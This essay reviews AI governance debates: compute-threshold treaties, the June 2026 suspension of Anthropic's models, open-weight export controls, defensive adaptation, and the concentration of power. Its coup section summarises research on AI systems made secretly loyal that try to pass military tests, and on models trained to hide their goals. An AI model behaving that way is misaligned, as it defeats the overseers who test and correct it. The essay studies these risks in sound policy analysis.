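Barnett advises governments to act early because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. He recommends that they find out where existing chips are, require new ones to report their location, and keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. He also recommends that developers report dangerous capabilities and incidents. He would limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing from large data centres instead. Small actors would still have access to computing, but the rental company would have a record of who they were.

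### The proposed agreement

The regime that Barnett wants to keep possible comes largely from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, including Barnett (2025). An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Under the 2025 draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that bans the development of artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

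Like existing threshold laws, the agreement would set its limits in compute:

| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Other training with more than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
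| Keeping chips outside a monitored site | Allowed up to the computing power or memory of 16 H100s |

The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for "systemic risk". The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example would use nine times the ban's limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, also exceeded the limit, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. They chose a low limit partly to leave room for better algorithms, and some of that room has probably gone. If efficiency has improved threefold since they wrote, a training run at the limit would now produce a model about as capable as DeepSeek-V3.

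A developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. An international technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also allow exceptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and other uses it considered safe.

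To enforce these limits, governments would first have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that police and intelligence agencies combine sales records, electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Owners would have to move large clusters into monitored sites, and chip factories would have to account for the chips they make. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring built into the hardware.

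The 16-chip limit would make illegal training very slow. At the useful speed assumed in the worked example, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the limit would have to drop from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years to give the same assurance. If it falls 60-fold a year, the limit would have to drop to one chip in about eight months. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research. Otherwise, they argue, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it is possible.

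Small actors could continue much of what they do now. Kimi K2.6 would fit within the 1,280-gigabyte memory limit for unmonitored chips, but Kimi K3 would exceed it even at 4 bits per weight and would have to run at a monitored site. The small fine-tuning job described earlier, at 6 × 10^19 FLOP, is far below every training limit. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can prevent people from using models whose weights are already public. Their agreement would limit how much more capable such models become but do little about the misuse of existing ones.

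### What the agreement would cost

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but accept them because better algorithms could otherwise cancel out the limits on compute. They would restrict only work that advances general AI capabilities or makes violations harder to detect. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such work, so interviews and whistleblower programmes could cover many of them.

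Drawing that line would be difficult in practice. A more efficient way to train a medical model may also make general models cheaper to train, and both universities and companies publish such methods. Barnett acknowledges that interviews with researchers would also be much less useful if AI systems could do the research themselves.

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The coalition would therefore deny chips and chip-making equipment to states that stayed out. It could also impose sanctions and, if those failed, take stronger action to disrupt a project, which Barnett says might in extreme cases mean military force.

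Arms control offers some encouragement, since the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But Scher and colleagues also point out that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea did so after leaving it. Most people regard that treaty as a success, but by the reasoning behind the AI agreement, even one such exception could be fatal. The AI agreement would therefore have to work much better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has.

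The agreement would also concentrate power. Its executive council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto, and their inspectors would decide on training runs throughout the coalition. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the monitoring, but reply that without an agreement, a company is likely to build superintelligence that perhaps one to ten people would control. This reply is strong if superintelligence is close, but a government that doubts it is close would be giving two foreign powers a say over its AI industry to prevent something it does not expect.

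Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and propose reaching one in stages. Until then, governments could still intervene after training but before release, when developers can test what a model can do.

### Hosted models and released weights

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could withdraw a closed model from its users even after release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order, received at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real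 time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported on 13 June that access had ended for all customers and that a US official had confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards. The company had seen the technique reveal a few minor software flaws that were already known, and said that other public models could find them too. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but its complaint about the process has some merit because the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

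Anthropic could switch the models off because it still controlled the weights. If the Commerce Department had found the same weakness in an open-weight model, it could have ordered an American developer to take down the weights, but it could not have recalled copies that people had already downloaded. Users of those copies could train the safeguards away, so they would not need a jailbreak.

According to an article in Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, under a licence that lets any business download the model and run it on its own hardware. The company advertised access without borders. An order against hosted models may therefore push customers towards models that no government can withdraw.

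### Whether a halt requires a ban on open weights

Barnett and Scher and colleagues mainly want to prevent dangerous models from existing. Some people who share that aim oppose a ban on open weights. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the main danger is AI that repeatedly improves itself at the leading laboratories. It argues that today's open-weight models are too weak to do this and that smaller developers lack the compute to use them for it. The author, who works for a company that serves open-weight models, therefore supports a pause in frontier development but considers a ban on open weights unnecessary.

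This argument is persuasive if the pause happens. If every new model stayed below a safe training limit, releasing its weights would add little to the risk of losing control of AI. Without a pause, later open-weight models may reach the abilities that made frontier models dangerous, and nobody could recall them once they were released. The argument also doesn't address the use of open-weight models for crimes such as hacking, which don't require a model to improve itself.

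Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* offers another reason to wait. Closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones for several years, so they should give some warning before an open-weight model becomes dangerous. A ban now would use up political capital that might be more valuable later. But six months' warning helps only if a government can act within that time, which would require legislation that already exists or passes unusually quickly.

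### What a ban could reach

The US government considered restrictions in the summer of 2026. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) expected the Trump administration to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which limits what American firms may export to them. A listing could make it harder for a Chinese developer to buy American technology, but would not by itself stop Americans from downloading the developer's models.

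Most of the AI industry objected to limits on open weights. Nvidia organised an open letter, which OpenAI and Google signed a few days after it came out (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). Anthropic did not sign, although it said it opposed a ban. These companies have commercial interests on both sides of the question. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, while Anthropic competes with these models and has never released one.

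Any American law has the same practical weakness, because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). An article in Tech Policy Press quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who thinks a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while malicious users abroad would still download the weights. The article replies that governments ban guns even though some criminals still get them.

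A ban on AI models is comparable to a gun ban up to a point, since either law can reduce harm without stopping everyone. But model files don't become scarcer when some people lose access to them, as guns do under a ban. A ban would probably work best against the largest models. Few people own enough hardware to run Kimi K3, so most would have to rent servers, and American rental companies would have to obey American law. A ban would be harder to enforce against a model that runs on a laptop, because its users don't need to rent servers.

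Export controls are also hard to apply to open weights because an exporter needs to know who is receiving the goods, and the publisher of a free download does not. An article in Just Security argues that developers would have to check every recipient's identity, which would end open access and still do little about misuse inside the country. In practice, a strict export rule for open weights would ban their open release. Another Just Security article warns that shutting down American open-weight development probably would not slow China. Supporters of open release also claim that it benefits research and competition, and a ban would give up those benefits at home while Chinese developers continued to publish.

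Khawam concludes that export controls can still work if applied at the right points. The clearest of these is just before publication, when the MONITOR Act would require approval.

### Weights and free speech

A rule that requires permission to publish weights may conflict with the US First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts have not settled whether this protection covers weights. The closest precedents concern encryption software. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program without an export licence. The court treated the code as speech and the licensing system as an unlawful restraint on it. It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source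 code.

Unlike source code, which programmers write partly for other people to read, weights come out of a training run, and nobody can read an idea directly from them. A government could argue that it was regulating what a model does. A similar argument succeeded in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), where a court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. Developers could answer that researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on their work, and that a licence requirement resembles the one in Bernstein's case.

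National security can also outweigh a free speech objection. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. A narrow rule, supported by tests showing a specific danger, would probably have a better chance in court than a ban on all open weights.

Existing US export rules also favour open release, because they generally exempt software that its developer has published for anyone to obtain. A rule from January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the largest closed models, but not open-weight ones. The Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply. The June directive also raised the question of whether giving a foreigner access to a hosted model counts as an export.

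### China's policy on open weights

The Chinese government's decisions may matter more for small actors than any American ban. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, August 2026) found that the government had not decided how to balance openness and control. In a speech that July, President Xi Jinping had called for China to encourage open source and for AI to remain secure and controllable.

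In October, China's Ministry of Commerce followed with a draft rule, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), that would add 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports. The ministry took public comments until 15 November. The draft excludes technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, so it would not recall models that are already public. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer or license the listed technologies abroad.

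In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua, Xie and Huang (2026) report the commerce ministry's explanation of the draft changes to China's export-control catalogue. Open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, approved almost as soon as a company applied. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and other online services without an export licence. A company that installed a restricted model on servers abroad would need one, though the ministry would make it easy to get in lower-risk cases, such as installation on the company's own overseas cloud. The draft bans exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, which the ministry said was partly because non-state actors might obtain such tools.

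The American order of June 2026 cut off access to hosted models, and a developer can restore or withdraw such access at any time. China's draft regulates transfers of the technology, which are much harder to undo, and does not restrict hosted access.

The system has so far let major releases proceed. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported, citing an account linked to state media, that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing was not cutting off the supply of open models but was making clear that it could. Automatic approval would not stop a dangerous model, but the ministry could make the procedure stricter before the next set of weights became public.

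## The case for preparing defences instead of policing every user

Compute thresholds and limits on release are both meant to control who gets a dangerous model. Other researchers expect small actors to get such models sooner or later, whatever governments do. They would use the time before that happens to make attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why we should expect such a delay.

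### Why large developers usually find dangerous capabilities first

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper over time because chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computation. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 by 2021. Pilz and colleagues define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets per dollar of training compute, so it includes gains from both better chips and better methods.

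As compute efficiency rises, more people can afford to train a model with a given capability. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A developer with a fixed budget can also train a more capable model, which they call the performance effect. The largest investors benefit from the same improvements, so they can stay ahead while others reach capabilities those investors already had.

A dangerous capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without human help, will therefore usually appear first at a company that spends heavily on compute. Smaller companies can reproduce it later, and individuals later still. Pilz and colleagues call the interval before malicious actors gain the capability the critical period. During that time the company can warn governments and use its model to build defences. By the time small actors catch up, the company should have an even better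 model to defend with.

There are exceptions. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon, and a small laboratory might be the first to build such a tool.

### A worked example

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today and algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold every year. The middle column of the table shows the access effect, and the right-hand column shows the performance effect.

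| Time from now | Cost of training a model with the original capability | Cost of matching a new $100 million model with today's methods |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 year | $17 million | $600 million |
| 2 years | $2.8 million | $3.6 billion |
| 3 years | $460,000 | $21.6 billion |

A group with $1 million to spend could train a model with the original capability after about two years and seven months. This wait depends heavily on the assumed rate of improvement, and estimates of the real rate differ widely. The group would wait more than four years if the yearly improvement were threefold, but less than 14 months if it were 60-fold, the top of the range Barnett cites.

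The example leaves out the cost of staff, data and failed experiments, and a small group may not know the methods that leading companies keep secret. The leaders have also raised their budgets much faster than others, which widens their lead. But cheaper chips help small groups. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, the cost after three years is about $160,000 instead of $460,000.

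Pilz and colleagues' most important simplification is to assume that people can use only the models they train themselves. They acknowledge that a developer who publishes weights spreads a capability at once. In the example, the training run still costs about $41 million after six months. But according to the Astral Codex Ten estimate mentioned earlier, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by only about six months. Small actors get the capability that early because a company with tens of millions of dollars has trained a similar model and given it away. The critical period may therefore depend more on what such companies publish than on when small actors can afford to train their own models.

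### From the model to a policy

In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner named this interval the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Toner argues that a government only has to watch the largest computing clusters to learn how close the leading companies are to human-level AI. But to stop novices from getting a model that could help them attack a power grid, it has to restrict a fixed level of ability, which gets cheaper to reach every year. She compares the second task to controlling uranium in a world where the amount needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

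Toner would therefore give up on trying to stop dangerous abilities from ever spreading, but she supports limited delays, such as companies keeping their newest models closed for a while. Earlier warning also lengthens the buffer, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps novices with biological work. Governments could use the time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, plan for recovery from large cyberattacks, develop vaccines and stockpile protective equipment. Toner is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these measures only as a sketch.

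Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already worked out a more systematic version. They define adaptation as reducing the harm to expect from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. The comparison is with climate policy, where governments cut emissions but also prepare for the warming that happens anyway. They distinguish measures by the point at which they interrupt an attack:

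| Type of measure | Purpose | Against deceptive emails sent to a company's staff | Against a cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make harmful use harder or riskier | Keep staff contact details private | Cooperate across borders to trace and prosecute attackers |
| Defence | Make an attempt less likely to succeed | Train staff and limit who can open sensitive files | Use AI to find and repair software flaws |
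| Remedy | Limit the damage from a successful attack | Plant false documents among the real ones | Give hospitals backup power and rehearse restarting the grid |

Bernardi and colleagues think that rules based on a fixed level of capability would apply to ever smaller developers and perhaps, one day, to individual citizens, which they consider "both impractical and undesirable". But they present adaptation as a complement to oversight of the leading developers, because adaptation depends on warnings from those developers.

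The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, than on nonproliferation. They recommended resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* and defend it against calls for stricter controls in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. They argue that nonproliferation is brittle because a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat it. Enforcing it would require controlling open weights, access to hosted models, and perhaps the movements of researchers. But a well-defended hospital is safer from every attacker, including one who uses no AI.

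Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence comes from the history of computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies wrote better software, tested it automatically and paid outsiders to report flaws. Governments did not restrict computers. Programs that search for flaws faster than any person have been freely available for years, and they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was painful and that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. The precedent is encouraging, but software companies had years to adjust, and open-weight models may trail frontier models by only months.

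More people also have to put money and effort into resilience. A limit on model releases burdens a few AI companies, and a president can often order it alone. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan say the US government does badly. They suspect this is why restrictions look attractive.

### Early access for defenders

Software repair became the largest test of this approach in April 2026. Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, but did not release it to the public. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes this as differential access, in which chosen defenders get a capability before others do. The head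 start was short. According to the Bank for International Settlements, other frontier models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, soon had similar abilities.

After a flaw is found, somebody has to confirm that it is real and report it to the people who maintain the software. The maintainers then have to write a correction, called a patch. Attackers can use the flaw until every user has installed the patch.

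Companies used the time to find and fix flaws in their own code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws found from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That count does not show how many of the flaws were fixed.

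Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Anthropic expected many more patches, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public and it was still early in that period. But on 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) showed 5,087 reported flaws of all severities and only 629 patches, or about 12%. Some of the reports were recent, and Anthropic warns that many users may not have installed a patch even when one exists.

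VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, gives a harsher account, reporting only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. Over the same two months, Anthropic's models found almost 12,000 more possible flaws. The figure of 217 is narrower than the dashboard's count of patches, but both show far more flaws being found than fixed.

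Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger, but the number could also be low because maintainers patched many of the flaws before attackers noticed them.

Anthropic has since moved some of its support from finding flaws to fixing them. In August it promised open-source security work $35 million in credits for using its models. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) observes that "credits are not maintainers", because a project still needs people to do the work. Anthropic also began to give business customers the results of code scans by its newer Mythos 5 model, including suggested patches, without letting them prompt the model themselves. This lets more defenders use the model's findings without giving attackers a way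 to request an exploit.

Early in November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, often using cheap open models. The attackers used no new weaknesses, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Many organisations had evidently not dealt with weaknesses they could have fixed before Mythos existed. Giving better models to leading software companies does little to protect organisations that do not install the patches.

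### Screening DNA orders

An attacker with a model's instructions for making a virus still needs the materials. Specialist companies make DNA to order, and they can screen each order before making anything by checking who the customer is and comparing the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms. In Bernardi and colleagues' scheme, this is an avoidance measure because it denies the attacker something the attack requires. Pilz and colleagues point out that screening could work even if the necessary knowledge were widely available.

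Like compute governance, screening DNA orders controls a physical input instead of information. Far fewer companies make DNA than run AI models, and a DNA company can do this without knowing which model a customer used and without anyone monitoring people's conversations with AI.

The protection is incomplete, however. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that the US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers with robust screening. This gives suppliers a commercial reason to screen, but it does not bind a malicious buyer, who can look for a supplier that does not screen. A buyer could also split an order among several companies, or alter a sequence so that the screening software misses it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists DNA screening as a resilience measure, but calls current resilience efforts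 in general "uneven and largely untested". Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to get past the controls.

### Where the argument can fail

Preparation helps only if it is finished before the capability spreads. A software company can fix a single flaw well within six months, but volunteers cannot fix tens of thousands in that time. Other defences take even longer. A hospital may need years to replace old equipment, and Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

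Toner accepts this risk, writing that if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together, "I don't particularly like our chances". She still thinks governments should make full use of each buffer rather than try to restrict access permanently. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that if restrictions can gain only a few months, investing in resilience is even more urgent. That is a good reason to start early, but it does not show that the defences will be ready in time.

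*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats a release of model weights as too risky if it creates more danger than society can absorb at that moment. The same model might therefore be acceptable in a well-prepared country and unacceptable elsewhere, but a developer cannot confine published weights to the well-prepared country.

A better model may not help the defender much against some capabilities. For example, Pilz and colleagues suggest that someone could design a toxin with a fairly weak protein model and that even a much stronger model might not find a cure. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, want governments to watch for capabilities that favour the attacker and be ready to delay their spread, if necessary through tighter control of compute. They therefore return to restrictions for the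 worst cases. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a biological attack also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, so society can defend itself at those steps. This answer is strong for attacks that need something physical but weaker for hacking, where the attacker needs little more than a computer, although defenders can at least examine their own code first.

The plan also depends on the first developer telling others what it has found. A company might keep a capability secret for commercial reasons, or fail to notice it in testing. Defenders would then lose some of their time to prepare without knowing it had begun. Lawfare warns that rules focused on release miss some of the most serious future risks, which may come from models that companies use internally. Preparing defences may therefore spare small actors from surveillance, but it still requires close oversight of large developers.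 Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments require leading developers to share information about their advanced models, and Bernardi and colleagues add outside assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

Even an open developer gains power from this arrangement, because it decides who gets protection first. Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners, and TNW reports that Europe got access to Mythos only after a standoff. Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that outsiders had to take the company's figures on trust. Anthropic does publish a digital fingerprint of each finding in its ledger, so that others can later check the details against it. The fingerprints make listed findings harder to alter, but they don't show whether the company left any out.

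The argument also does not answer Barnett's fear that people could lose control of AI altogether. Toner limits her case to misuse by people and is much less confident that societies could adapt to machines more capable than themselves. Pilz and colleagues similarly concede that if developers cannot control their most advanced models, they will struggle to use them for defence, and governments may have to halt some areas of research.

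## The case for spreading AI so that a few firms and states do not control it

Giving defenders early access leaves the strongest models with their developers, who decide who else may use them. Some writers think this power is more dangerous than anything a small actor might do with a copied model. A criminal with one server can run a few copies of a strong model, while a leading developer can run hundreds of thousands and keep its best model to itself. Many of these writers would publish model weights so that no company or government controls everyone else's access. Others would share the strongest models only among institutions that can check one another.

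### How control of compute becomes power over other people

A frontier model costs a lot to train but little to provide to each additional customer. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that natural monopolies have the same cost structure. A newcomer has to pay for a training run before it earns anything, while an established company can cut its prices and still cover its running costs.

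The market is already concentrated. Three providers handle about 88% of the requests that US businesses' software sends to online AI models, according to Hrant Kostanyan in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Kostanyan works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models. The figure probably leaves out models that businesses run on their own servers. Still, a business that has built its products around one of the three has few alternatives if that provider raises prices or changes its terms.

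A provider can also refuse service altogether. American AI companies block their services from China, as Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission, and China's internet controls block them too. A government can also force a company to refuse service, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. Lohn thinks the world's reliance on American technology gives the United States leverage, and that leverage worries some of the countries that rely on it.

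Developers use new models internally for months before releasing them. Davidson and colleagues expect this head start to matter more once AI does most AI research, because a developer could then make a lot of progress while everyone else still had the older model. They also expect companies to withhold the most dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking and weapons design, for safety reasons. A policy that keeps these abilities from criminals may therefore mean that only a handful of executives and officials have access to them.

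Control of compute brings political influence. In 2025 the US government blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. Phenomenal World (2025) credits personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with persuading President Trump to drop the ban. Huang lobbied to sell chips more widely, but Davidson and colleagues worry that a leading AI developer would lobby for restrictions on its competitors.

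### How a small group could seize a state

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues argue that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check, and describe three ways a small group could use it to take over a country.

A leader could openly demand obedient machines. For example, a president might insist that military robots follow the commander-in-chief's orders. If war seemed close, the army might deploy the robots before anyone had decided whether they should obey the law or the president when the two conflict.

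An executive could instead order the company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation would pass that loyalty on to its successor. The army might eventually buy one of these systems. The army's tests could come too late to reveal the loyalty, because the system would already be trying to pass them.

The remaining route is exclusive access to AI far better than any other. A small group could use it to hack military systems, design weapons or plan a political takeover, even if the government had not yet adopted AI widely. The group would not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

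Compute limits the size of such an AI workforce. Davidson and colleagues calculate that by 2030 one project might run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a human-level system, each working about five times as many hours as a person. This assumes that the system needs no more computation than a human brain, but nobody knows whether that is true.

All three routes require AI that outperforms top experts in fields such as hacking and strategy, and Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that this was far beyond the systems of the time. The first two also require governments to hand important work, including the use of force, to machines. Researchers have trained models to hide their goals until they can act on them, which is some early evidence that secret loyalties are possible. But this deception was basic and easy to discover, and inserting it into a major model would have taken so much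 work that coworkers would probably have noticed. This protection weakens as AI systems replace those coworkers.

Davidson and colleagues think that a takeover would remain difficult if everyone had similar abilities, because different groups could keep each other in check. This is the main way their argument supports spreading AI. To keep each other in check, though, these groups would need enough compute as well as a good model.

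Dario Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian state might build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military domination or repression, as he warned in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic. He suggested that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security ministry. He would therefore deny China advanced chips. This might prevent one concentration of power, but it would leave even more of the world's compute with American companies.

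### What open weights change

Someone who has a model's weights and suitable hardware can keep using the model whatever its developer decides. Interest in such independence grew after the June 2026 order. Within two days, according to Lawfare, Rio de Janeiro's city government had published a model built on Qwen, an open-weight series from the Chinese company Alibaba. The policy researcher Saif Khan predicted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that much of the world would now lean somewhat more towards Chinese open-weight models.

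CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that published weights also make it easier for newcomers to enter the market, because anyone can inspect and change them. An outside researcher can test an open-weight model for hidden behaviour without the developer's permission. But Davidson and colleagues want auditors to examine the training data and code as well, and developers often keep these private even when they publish the weights.

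Open weights also push prices towards the cost of the computing, because any company with enough servers can compete to offer an open-weight model, as Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer explain in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026). The technology companies that signed Microsoft's July 2026 letter against a ban, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, compare open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet.

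The case is strongest for countries that cannot train frontier models themselves. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so the country has roughly 70 times as much capacity per person as the rest of the world. Chinese companies own only about 5% of AI compute, according to the Epoch AI estimate mentioned earlier. Hedlin also cites a count in which American developers produced 59 significant models in 2025 and Chinese developers 35, while France and the United Kingdom produced one each.

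Many governments are using open weights to make up for this. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty are developing language models, and 40 of those disclose how. Seventeen started from scratch, 19 built on an existing open-weight model and four did both, so more than half of the 40 depend at least partly on weights that others published.

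The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds that countries increasingly see open weights as the most practical way to avoid depending on one supplier. But CNAS (2026) argues that countries should care more about keeping services running in a crisis than about where the computers are, and that American companies can often offer more reliable services than domestic ones. This argument is convincing if the crisis is a fire or a military attack on a data centre, but less so if it is an order from the US government, a risk that many countries are hedging against, according to a CNAS article in Lawfare (2026).

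### Who still owns the computers

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West doubt that publishing models does much to spread power. In their 2023 preprint, *Open (For Business)*, they complained that companies use "open" loosely and often as marketing. In a 2024 *Nature* article, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, they accept that openness lets outsiders examine, reuse and extend a model. But they argue that it does not by itself reduce the concentration of power, because large companies still control the compute, much of the data and the main routes to customers. A company can give a model away and still profit when people rent its servers to run it.

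The open-weight market of 2026 supports much of this argument. Kimi K3 is too large for most users to run on their own hardware, and the companies that host open-weight models include Amazon and Microsoft, which already own much of the world's AI compute. Equal access to a model also doesn't give people equal power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had more than 200,000 times the computing power of an eight-H100 server, by Epoch AI's middle estimate. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* concludes that as Chinese and American models approach parity, compute becomes the deciding factor.

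But open release has weakened the leading developers' hold on their customers. Webster notes that OpenAI and Anthropic now face cheaper competition from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. Lohn writes that even large American companies use Chinese models, because they can run them on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to an American AI company. Widder and colleagues are right that openness alone does not change who owns the compute, but it still limits what some of the owners can do.

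| Power of a leading developer | What open weights change | What they leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Setting prices and terms | Customers can move to another host or model | A few companies own most of the compute that hosts need |
| Cutting off access | Nobody can switch off a copy on the user's own hardware | A cloud company can refuse to rent out servers |
| Keeping the best model for internal use | A published rival may narrow the gap | The developer can still keep its own best model secret |
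| Influencing lawmakers | Businesses that rely on open models also lobby | The largest companies can spend the most on lobbying |
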